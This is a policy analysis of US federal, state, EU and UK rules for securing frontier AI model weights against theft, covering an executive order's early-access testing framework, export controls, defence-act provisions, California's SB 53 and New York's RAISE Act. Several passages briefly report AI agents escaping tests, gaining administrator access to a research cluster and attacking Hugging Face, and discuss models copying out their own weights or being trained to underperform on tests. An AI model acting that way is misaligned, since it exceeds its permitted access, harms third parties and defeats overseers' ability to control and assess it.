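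2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

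The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the model's release to partners. Some press summaries wrongly count them back from the public release. If a company planned to give a model to partners on 1 September and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 2 August, about three months before the public. A draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

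Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order does not define these requirements or name anyone to judge whether they are adequate.

Trump also specified that the section does not authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. Congress could still require better security, and agencies could still use powers they already have.

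### Does the order protect weights?

The order contains no request or requirement that companies secure their own model weights, and the word "weights" does not appear in it. Its safeguards on early access are conditions for sharing a model with the government and don't cover the copies a company keeps. A developer could therefore take full part in the framework and comply with the order while leaving its weights on an unguarded server.

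The order therefore contains few measures to achieve the aim of preventing intellectual property theft. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists eight things the order does, and none is a measure for securing AI developers. Developers might benefit indirectly, because the clearinghouse could find flaws in software that they also use, and faster patches would close one of the most common routes to the weights.

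The section on crime applies just as loosely to the theft of weights. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. That would cover a thief who used an AI agent to break into a developer's network, but not an employee like Linwei Ding or a thief who bribed an engineer. The order does not name the laws on trade secrets and economic espionage, under which prosecutors charged Ding.

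A presidential memorandum from the same month directs national security agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that power them from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Like Biden's 2024 memorandum, it gives the job to agencies. It also covers both models and data centres, as the Action Plan does, so White House policy on paper does not treat theft as the only danger. The April memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, deals with the misuse of models through their ordinary interfaces.

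### A framework that nobody outside can read

The order's deadline, 60 days after signing, was 1 August. The administration met it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported on 3 August that companies had been invited to review the framework.

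*White House AI Framework Excludes Open-Weight Models From Federal Security Review* (Park, 2026) gives the most detailed public account. It describes a briefing on 4 August at which industry leaders learned that the framework covers only closed-weight models. CAISI would run the framework, and companies would give up to 30 days of early access for cybersecurity tests. Officials reportedly said that the exclusion of open-weight models could change as the technology advances, and the text says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

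This account may not be fully reliable. Park writes that the White House missed a deadline that Constantin says it met, and calls the same 30-day period both voluntary and mandatory. The order gave the NSA the central decision and NIST, which includes CAISI, only a consulting role, so a leading role for CAISI would depart from the order. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models among the things the public did not know.

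If the framework does exclude open-weight models, the exclusion makes sense for theft, since anyone may download the weights, but much less sense for hacking. The framework is meant to give defenders a head start on models that can find and exploit software flaws, and an open-weight model with that ability gives attackers the same help without accounts or monitoring. Early access would arguably matter more for such a model, because its developer cannot withdraw it after release. Much of the leading open-weight work also comes from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to offer the NSA a preview whatever the framework said.

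The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner's article appeared. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them to avoid designation. It is harder to see why the rules on who may hold a model and how they must protect it should also be secret.

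### Does early access create new places to leak from?

The effect of early access on the risk of theft depends on what "access" means, which the order leaves open. It could mean an account through which officials send requests to a model on the company's own computers, in which case the weights would stay there. It could also mean a copy of the weights on a government network, which RAND would call on-premises deployment. The classified tests give agencies some reason to prefer a copy, because an agency that wants to keep its questions secret cannot send them to a company's ordinary servers. A compromise would be a secure facility at the company, with staff who hold security clearances.

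Model weights shared outside the company that made them have leaked before, as LLaMA's and Miqu's did. But the NSA's classified networks are cut off from the internet and its staff hold clearances, so a copy there may well be safer than the original at a company that reviewers place at or just below SL3. There is less reason to trust security at other agencies, given the suspected Chinese break-ins at several of them, and a single government testing site would give thieves one place to target for several companies' models.

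The partners are the weaker point. They probably need only accounts, so the main danger is that outsiders will use a restricted model, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, rather than steal its weights. The order calls on officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations have tight budgets and small security teams, as Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, a collection of comments by Rosen and O'Brien. Kraprayoon worries that they will struggle to make good use of a powerful model. They will also struggle to keep intruders out of their accounts. If 20 partners each had an independent 2% chance of letting someone in, the chance that at least one did would be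 about 33%.

That risk has to be weighed against the benefit to organisations such as hospitals and utilities. A model that can find serious flaws will probably find some in the software they run, and they are better off learning of them before the public release. A company can also close a hijacked account. Morgan Lewis advises companies to examine the government's confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, and how long any access would last, before agreeing to take part. The most useful condition for protecting a developer's weights would be that they never leave its own systems.

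In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British government testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler reason, "Because they’re American companies". Fewer early recipients means fewer places from which a model could leak, but the request seems to have been about which government tests first. It also delays testing by the British institute, which is one of the most experienced testers of frontier models and worked with the US government on the assessment of Kimi K3.

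### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the name Trump now prefers for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the accord's four layers of controls. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process.

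None of the four layers covers protecting models from theft. The first comes closest because it mentions cybersecurity, but it covers what a model might do to others. According to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, companies are supposed to keep their models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways. This emphasis is understandable after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had got into systems outside their tests. The other three layers only check the controls in the first, so an auditor could approve everything in the accord without looking at how the company stores its weights.

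All of the six companies except xAI had promised in the 2023 commitments to protect their weights. So the White House asked for less on weight protection in 2026 than it had in 2023, although the models had become far more capable.

Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, compares the accord with the agreements that committee negotiates, which by law must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin notes that the signatories only "believe" that companies "should" adopt the four layers. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. They could address weight security at those meetings, but they don't have to. The 2023 pledge on weights would also fail Martin's test, because there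 was no way to verify or enforce it. Executive Order 14110 came closer, since it let the government monitor what companies were doing.

### Too little oversight or too much?

The IAPS researchers welcomed the June order but thought it covered too few models. Theo Bearman wants designation to depend on a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to automate AI research, as well as its hacking ability. Bearman also argues for outside evaluators, longer access where testers need it, and clear expectations about what a company will do with the findings before releasing the model more widely.

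Joe O'Brien's objection matters most for theft. Companies use their best models internally, often long before release, and may never release some of them. A developer can ask the NSA to assess any model under development, but the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release to partners, and a model that a company intends to keep to itself has no release date. The models that *The Cipher Brief* considered most attractive to foreign spies could therefore remain outside the framework. O'Brien wants the NSA to include them explicitly. That would show the government which models most need protection, but it would not make them more secure by itself.

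Others want legal requirements. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. That is a fair point about judging how a model works, but a much weaker one about weight security, because an inspector can check who has access, how logins work and how much data leaves the building without understanding the model.

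People who distrust regulation, by contrast, tend to like the accord and to be uneasy about the framework. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (listed as Londono, 2026). The worry about the framework is that it may not stay voluntary. In July, Hess (2026) asked in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether companies could really refuse, and the title of Conner's article calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The government is also a large customer, so a company with contracts at stake may not feel free to decline an invitation from the NSA, whatever the order says about licensing. In August, technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts while lawmakers attacked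 an "ad-hoc" AI strategy, according to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

Stan reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right has called for the secret framework to be published. Stan argues that large developers have read the rules, while smaller ones, including most open-source developers, have not. Publication would also show whether the government has set any minimum protection for the model copies and accounts that early access creates.

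## Which federal laws and rules protect weights?

Federal law punishes the theft of model weights. An export rule also restricts sending some weights abroad, but the Commerce Department no longer enforces it. Few federal measures would set standards for how well a company guards its weights, and the main ones still in use apply to the Defense Department and its suppliers.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Whom it reaches |
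|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Still on the books in May 2026, but Commerce does not enforce it | Requires a licence to export certain closed weights | Exporters |
| Commerce directive, June 2026 | Withdrawn after 18 days | Required a licence before any foreigner could use two models | Anthropic |
| Defence act, section 1512 | Law | Orders a policy on AI security | The Defense Department |
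| Defence act, section 1513 | Law, but contractors' duties depend on further rules | Orders security standards covering theft and tampering | The department's AI contractors |
| Defence act, section 6601 | Law | Orders guidance against theft and sabotage by states | The National Security Agency (NSA) |
| S. 4656 | Bill | Would require reports of stolen weights within 72 hours | Suppliers of frontier models to the department |

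### The 2025 export rule

In the last week of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly limited exports of AI chips, but it also added model weights to the technologies that need an export licence, under the classification 4E091. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that this covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting requirement. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, but Commerce would normally approve exports to 18 partners, such as Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and refuse the rest.

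The threshold could rise because the rule, as given in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Restricting a closed model achieves little when anyone can download one that is just as good. If matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, closed models trained with less than that would need no licence.

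Companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries could also export weights without a licence under an exception. They could store the weights almost anywhere except China and other countries under a US arms embargo, as long as the facility met three sets of security conditions:

- **Buildings and systems.** The facility had to meet the federal government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, FedRAMP High, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
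- **Weights.** The weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used. The company had to monitor and limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave direct or indirect access to them.
- **People.** The company had to vet everyone with unescorted access and run a programme against insider threats. Former employees of the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could not have such access.

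The conditions on weights were based on the same reasoning as upload limits. Any interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months had to be narrow and carefully reviewed, such as an ordinary inference service. For a 1-terabyte model, this requirement applied to any interface that could send more than about 5.5 gigabytes a day (1,000 gigabytes ÷ 182.5 days). A service that sends out a terabyte a day reaches that amount in eight minutes, so every popular model would have needed a narrow, reviewed interface. The rule also gave the integrity and availability of weights the same high rating as their confidentiality.

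These conditions were much more specific than anything the White House has asked of developers. But they applied only to companies that used the exception or joined a related approval scheme for data centres that import chips. A developer that kept its weights in its own American data centres exported nothing and did not need the exception, so the rule would have protected those weights less well than copies held abroad.

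### Withdrawn but not repealed

Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Companies had until a year after publication to meet the security conditions, according to BIS (2025), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. Commerce has therefore never enforced those conditions.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce had only begun the process of rescinding it, though many accounts, including an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, describe it as rescinded. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted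 to Congress.

In February 2026, Commerce sent the White House a final rule for review. An earlier official notice had said this rule would rescind parts of the 2025 rule. Commerce withdrew the new rule in March, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Companies that export covered weights without a licence therefore take a small legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a later administration could in principle pursue exports made now. A company could argue in response that it had relied on Commerce's announcement.

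### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

In June 2026 Commerce briefly placed export controls on two Anthropic models. Anthropic announced the order, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent it. The order, a letter dated 12 June and signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

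The order followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards that could give users access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It was not a response to stolen weights. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too.

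On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later Commerce dropped the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The directive raised the question of whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the same reasoning applies to AI models, because a user sees only the answers. But giving a foreigner the weights probably would be an export.

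Commerce's best counterargument is that users can distill the model. The essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that customers run, but the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew it a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

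A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power now. The bill would affect who may use a model but would not make its weights harder to steal.

### Why export controls do not keep thieves out

Export controls apply to the person who transfers a technology. A developer needs permission to put its controlled weights in a foreign data centre, and an employee who takes such weights to another country commits an offence. But a foreign intelligence service will ignore the licence requirement, and it faces little risk of prosecution in the United States.

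The controls also barely address how a company protects weights it keeps in the United States. Under Commerce's 2016 guidance, which the Harvard essay discusses, "theoretical or potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it. A developer could therefore leave its weights badly protected without breaking export law, at least until a foreigner obtained them. Tech Policy Press notes that the leading American models usually run on servers in the United States, so their weights never cross a border in normal use.

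Export controls can still help indirectly. They limit the number of copies abroad, and the government can make good security a condition of permission to export, as the 2025 exception did. They are much less useful after a leak. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they are public. The government cannot recall the file after that, but it can restrict other things that a user needs, such as chips.

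### What the defence act requires

The main federal provisions on the security of AI systems are in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Congress passes a version of this act every year to set policy for the military.

**Section 1512** gave the Defense Department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a security policy for all the AI it uses. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must cover tampering with models, model extraction, leaked data, attacks through suppliers and malicious code hidden in saved model files. The department also had to review its own practices and report to the congressional armed services committees by 31 August. Three weeks before that deadline, Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still to come. It is unclear whether the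 department met either deadline, and the section does not require it to publish the policy or the report.

**Section 1513** matters more to developers because it leads to binding requirements on contractors. The department must write a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards, then change its procurement rules to make contractors follow them. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must cover insiders, poisoned data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. Protection must be proportional to the harm that stealing or altering the technology would cause. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

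The section names model weights, along with source code, training data and details of the methods used to build a system. It covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department under contract, which could include a cloud provider as well as the developer.

The limits of that coverage are less clear. The standards apply to AI that the department has acquired and to the components involved in developing and running it. If the department uses the same model as the public, the developer may have to protect every copy of the model's weights, since a thief could take any of them. But the section probably would not cover a more capable model that the developer keeps for its own research and that the department has not acquired.

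Section 1513 also sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Its only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when a progress report to Congress was due (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026). The framework must build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses how well defence contractors protect sensitive data. CMMC is a discouraging precedent, because it began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and the department did not complete its rules until autumn 2025. In July 2026 the department suspended the scheme's second phase, planned for November, while it sought ways to reduce the burden on companies. The suspension could also delay the AI standards.

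Congress told the department to weigh the benefits of better security against the harm of slowing AI development, so the resulting standards could be much weaker than the section's strictest language suggests. But strong standards could spread beyond defence work. Crowell & Moring expect the department's buying power to influence security standards across the market. A developer may also find it easier to protect all its models in the same way than to run two separate systems.

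**Section 6601** deals most directly with the theft of frontier models. It directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, including by identifying weaknesses in cybersecurity and the AI supply chain (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for this work (Kraus, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, 2026).

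Companies do not have to follow the guidance. Its value will depend largely on how much the NSA can share about state hackers without revealing its sources.

### A bill to make contractors report thefts

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The bill as introduced lists no cosponsors. It went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

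Most of the bill restricts how the military may use AI, for example in nuclear targeting, autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. One section would require companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department to report "covered incidents". These include the theft, unauthorised acquisition or exfiltration of model weights, and unauthorised access to them, even when a model tries to copy out its own weights or break into a system that holds them. Companies would also have to report credible evidence of an attempted theft, or of a serious weakness that could allow one.

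A company would have 72 hours from discovery to report an incident of this kind. The same deadline would apply to poisoned training data, altered checkpoints or system prompts, compromised suppliers, and attempts by foreign adversaries to gain access through insiders. Companies would have seven days to report newly discovered backdoors and access control failures. The department would pass the reports to the NSA's AI Security Center and US Cyber Command, among others, and notify Congress within seven days.

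The duty is broader than section 1513 because it covers incidents involving any AI model that the contractor has developed, trained or hosted, whether or not the department uses it. A supplier would therefore have to report the theft of an unreleased research model.

Two incidents from 2026 show how the definitions might work, assuming that the companies involved were covered contractors:

- The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview in April apparently never obtained its weights, so the 72-hour rule on stolen weights would not clearly apply. The flaw that let them in would probably count as a failure of access controls, with a seven-day deadline.
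- In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. If that cluster held weights, the company would have had 72 hours to report the break-in, even if the agents copied nothing.

The main practical problem is that the bill covers "attempts". A large AI company probably faces attempted intrusions every day, so the department could receive thousands of trivial reports. The bill would give the department 90 days to publish guidance with examples of what to report. A more fundamental problem is that companies can report only the thefts they discover. The bill also sets no standard for protecting weights, though it might encourage better security because companies would rather not report embarrassing failures. The same reluctance could also tempt them not to look too hard for thefts.

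Gillibrand's reporting duty may be more likely to pass as part of a larger law. Kraus notes that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has been part of the annual defence act. The committee that received S. 4656 also writes the Senate's version of that act, so the fiscal 2027 act would be an obvious place for the reporting duty, without the bill's more contentious limits on weapons.

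### What the law can do after a theft

Trade-secret and computer-crime laws apply to any developer, with or without a government contract. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, and prosecutors used it against Linwei Ding. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue thieves in federal court. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers outsiders who break into a company's computers, but it is less useful against insiders, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not break this law merely by misusing information they are allowed to access. An engineer who was entitled to open the weight file and then copied it for a competitor might therefore have committed only the trade-secret offence. All these laws work best against people within reach of US courts, which can punish a thief and sometimes stop a competitor from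 using a stolen model, but cannot make a published file secret again.

Trade-secret law also gives companies a modest reason to protect their weights. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, so a careless company could lose its case. But this is a condition for getting help from the courts, not a duty to the public, and a company could easily meet it with defences that would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

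### A developer with no defence contract

If an American company trains a frontier model, keeps the weights in the United States and sells nothing to the Defense Department, no federal rule appears to require any particular level of security for those weights. Contracts with civilian agencies may oblige the company to meet federal standards for cloud services, but mainly for the systems those agencies use. The company is also free to ignore any guidance the NSA produces under section 6601.

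If the 2025 export rule covers a model, a company that stores a copy of the weights abroad formally needs a licence, unless it meets the exception's conditions on guards, dedicated machines and limits on outgoing data. Those conditions are the closest thing to a federal security standard for a private developer's weights, but the Commerce Department has told its staff not to enforce them.

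## What do US states and other governments require?

Since January 2026, California has required large developers, including those outside the federal rules, to publish how they secure their weights and to do what they published. An almost identical New York law takes effect in January 2027. The European Union goes further and requires the security to be adequate. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary guidance, and China has proposed limits on sending certain models abroad.

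| Measure | Who is covered | What they must do about weights | What they must report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow their own practices for securing unreleased weights | Theft, tampering or unauthorised access that causes death or injury, within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
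| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, if the model has a link to the state | The same, described "in detail" | The same incidents, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Serious incidents; under the Code, serious security breaches within 5 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
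| UK: voluntary code | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | Track and protect models, and limit how fast outsiders can query them | Nothing specific to weights | None |
| China: draft export catalogue | Exporters of the listed technologies | Get a licence before deploying restricted models abroad | Some transfers, by registering them in advance | Set by existing trade law |

### California's SB 53

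SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This requirement covers both theft and tampering, whether by insiders or hackers.

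The law sets no minimum level of protection. A company could describe defences that would stop only amateurs and still comply, as long as it had them in place. But the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so companies' promises about their weights now have some legal force, unlike those in the White House's 2023 commitments and 2026 accord. This also gives companies a reason to promise little and to word it vaguely. The fine is small, too, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

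SB 53 does not define "unreleased". The word most naturally means weights that the developer has not published, even if customers use the model over the internet. However, the same law requires developers to state a model's "release date" when they make it available to customers, so a company could argue that the duty ends once a model is on sale. That reading would exclude the copies on inference servers, which are among the most exposed, and legislators probably did not intend it.

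Outsiders may not learn much from the frameworks, because developers can remove details to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity. Developers must describe and justify what they removed, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This requirement covers models that a company never releases, which the White House's testing framework may not cover.

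### When a theft becomes a reportable incident

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Accessing, changing or exfiltrating weights without authorisation counts only if it results in "death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model, the developer would not have to report it under this definition unless the developer discovered that someone had been killed or injured as a result.

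Another category covers harm from catastrophic risks. A theft that led to an autonomous AI cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage could be reportable under it even if nobody was hurt, but this category also applies only after harm has happened.

Legislators chose this approach deliberately. An analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The change spares the state many reports about minor intrusions, but officials may not hear about a theft until it is too late to prevent the harm. The federal bill S. 4656 would make the theft itself reportable, but only for suppliers of frontier models to the Defense Department.

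SB 53 requires every developer that has trained a model above the threshold to report incidents, whatever its revenue, but its penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue would have to report an incident but would not face a fine under the law for failing to do so.

The law's whistleblower protections may be more useful for discovering weak security. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many people who guard weights. A covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company is not following its published security practices can tell the attorney general, even if no theft or injury has occurred, and the company may not punish them for it.

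California can also use older laws. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its heading, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and, by OpenAI's own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. If the state wins, general laws may be a stronger check on poor security than SB 53's fines.

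### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copy California's wording on unreleased weights and incidents, including the condition that someone must die or be injured.

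New York's law is stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle security, while SB 53 requires only that they describe their approach. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. The office may consider adding reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask about thefts that have not hurt anyone.

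The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 was much tougher than the current law. It made the theft of weights a reportable incident if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had happened. Maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

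### Have federal moves changed the state laws?

Federal attempts to override state AI laws do not appear to have changed either law so far. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot override a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress, and there is no sign yet of a federal lawsuit against SB 53.

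A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July two of its backers, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, joined other House members in proposing the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for risk management, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

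The effect of federal pre-emption on the protection of weights would depend on what replaced the state laws. Requiring independent audits could be an improvement, because neither California nor New York requires outside checks of a company's security. But if Congress overrode the state laws without adding its own rules on weights, most American developers would lose their clearest legal duty to keep their own security promises. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets California accept federal incident reports in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

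### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest general duty. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. A closed model with Kimi K3's design would exceed the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training.

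The Act does not define "adequate", but companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 as a guide. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, for demonstrating compliance. A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Code's safety and security chapter, published as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), sets a fairly high general standard, under which appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art".

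Each signatory must set a Security Goal that specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The first two groups roughly correspond to RAND's SL3. A company must plan for foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack, but after a year of public warnings about Chinese hackers, a leading American developer would find it hard to claim that it does not expect this.

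Anthropic signed the Code but says sophisticated insiders are outside the scope of its current safeguards. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, will have to decide whether a company can meet the Code's insider requirement by planning only for less capable insiders.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the protection of unreleased parameters and defence against insiders among the Code's security measures. In more detail, signatories should:

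- keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and use confidential computing where appropriate
- restrict and harden the interfaces through which people and software reach the weights, for example by limiting the rate of output
- check the backgrounds of people with access
- look for signs of tampering in training data
- have outsiders review and test the company's security

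Many of these match the urgent measures that RAND recommended in 2024. Signatories may replace a measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The security commitment stops applying once a company publishes a model's weights, and it exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download. The US export rule of January 2025 made a similar exception.

The Code's reporting rules are also stricter than the state laws'. Signatories have two days to report that a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. The Code counts the exfiltration of weights as such a breach, whether by a person or by the model itself, so a signatory that discovered a theft would have to tell the AI Office within days, even if nobody had been hurt. A company that has not signed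 has only the Act's more general duty to report serious incidents, which the Act defines by the harm they cause.

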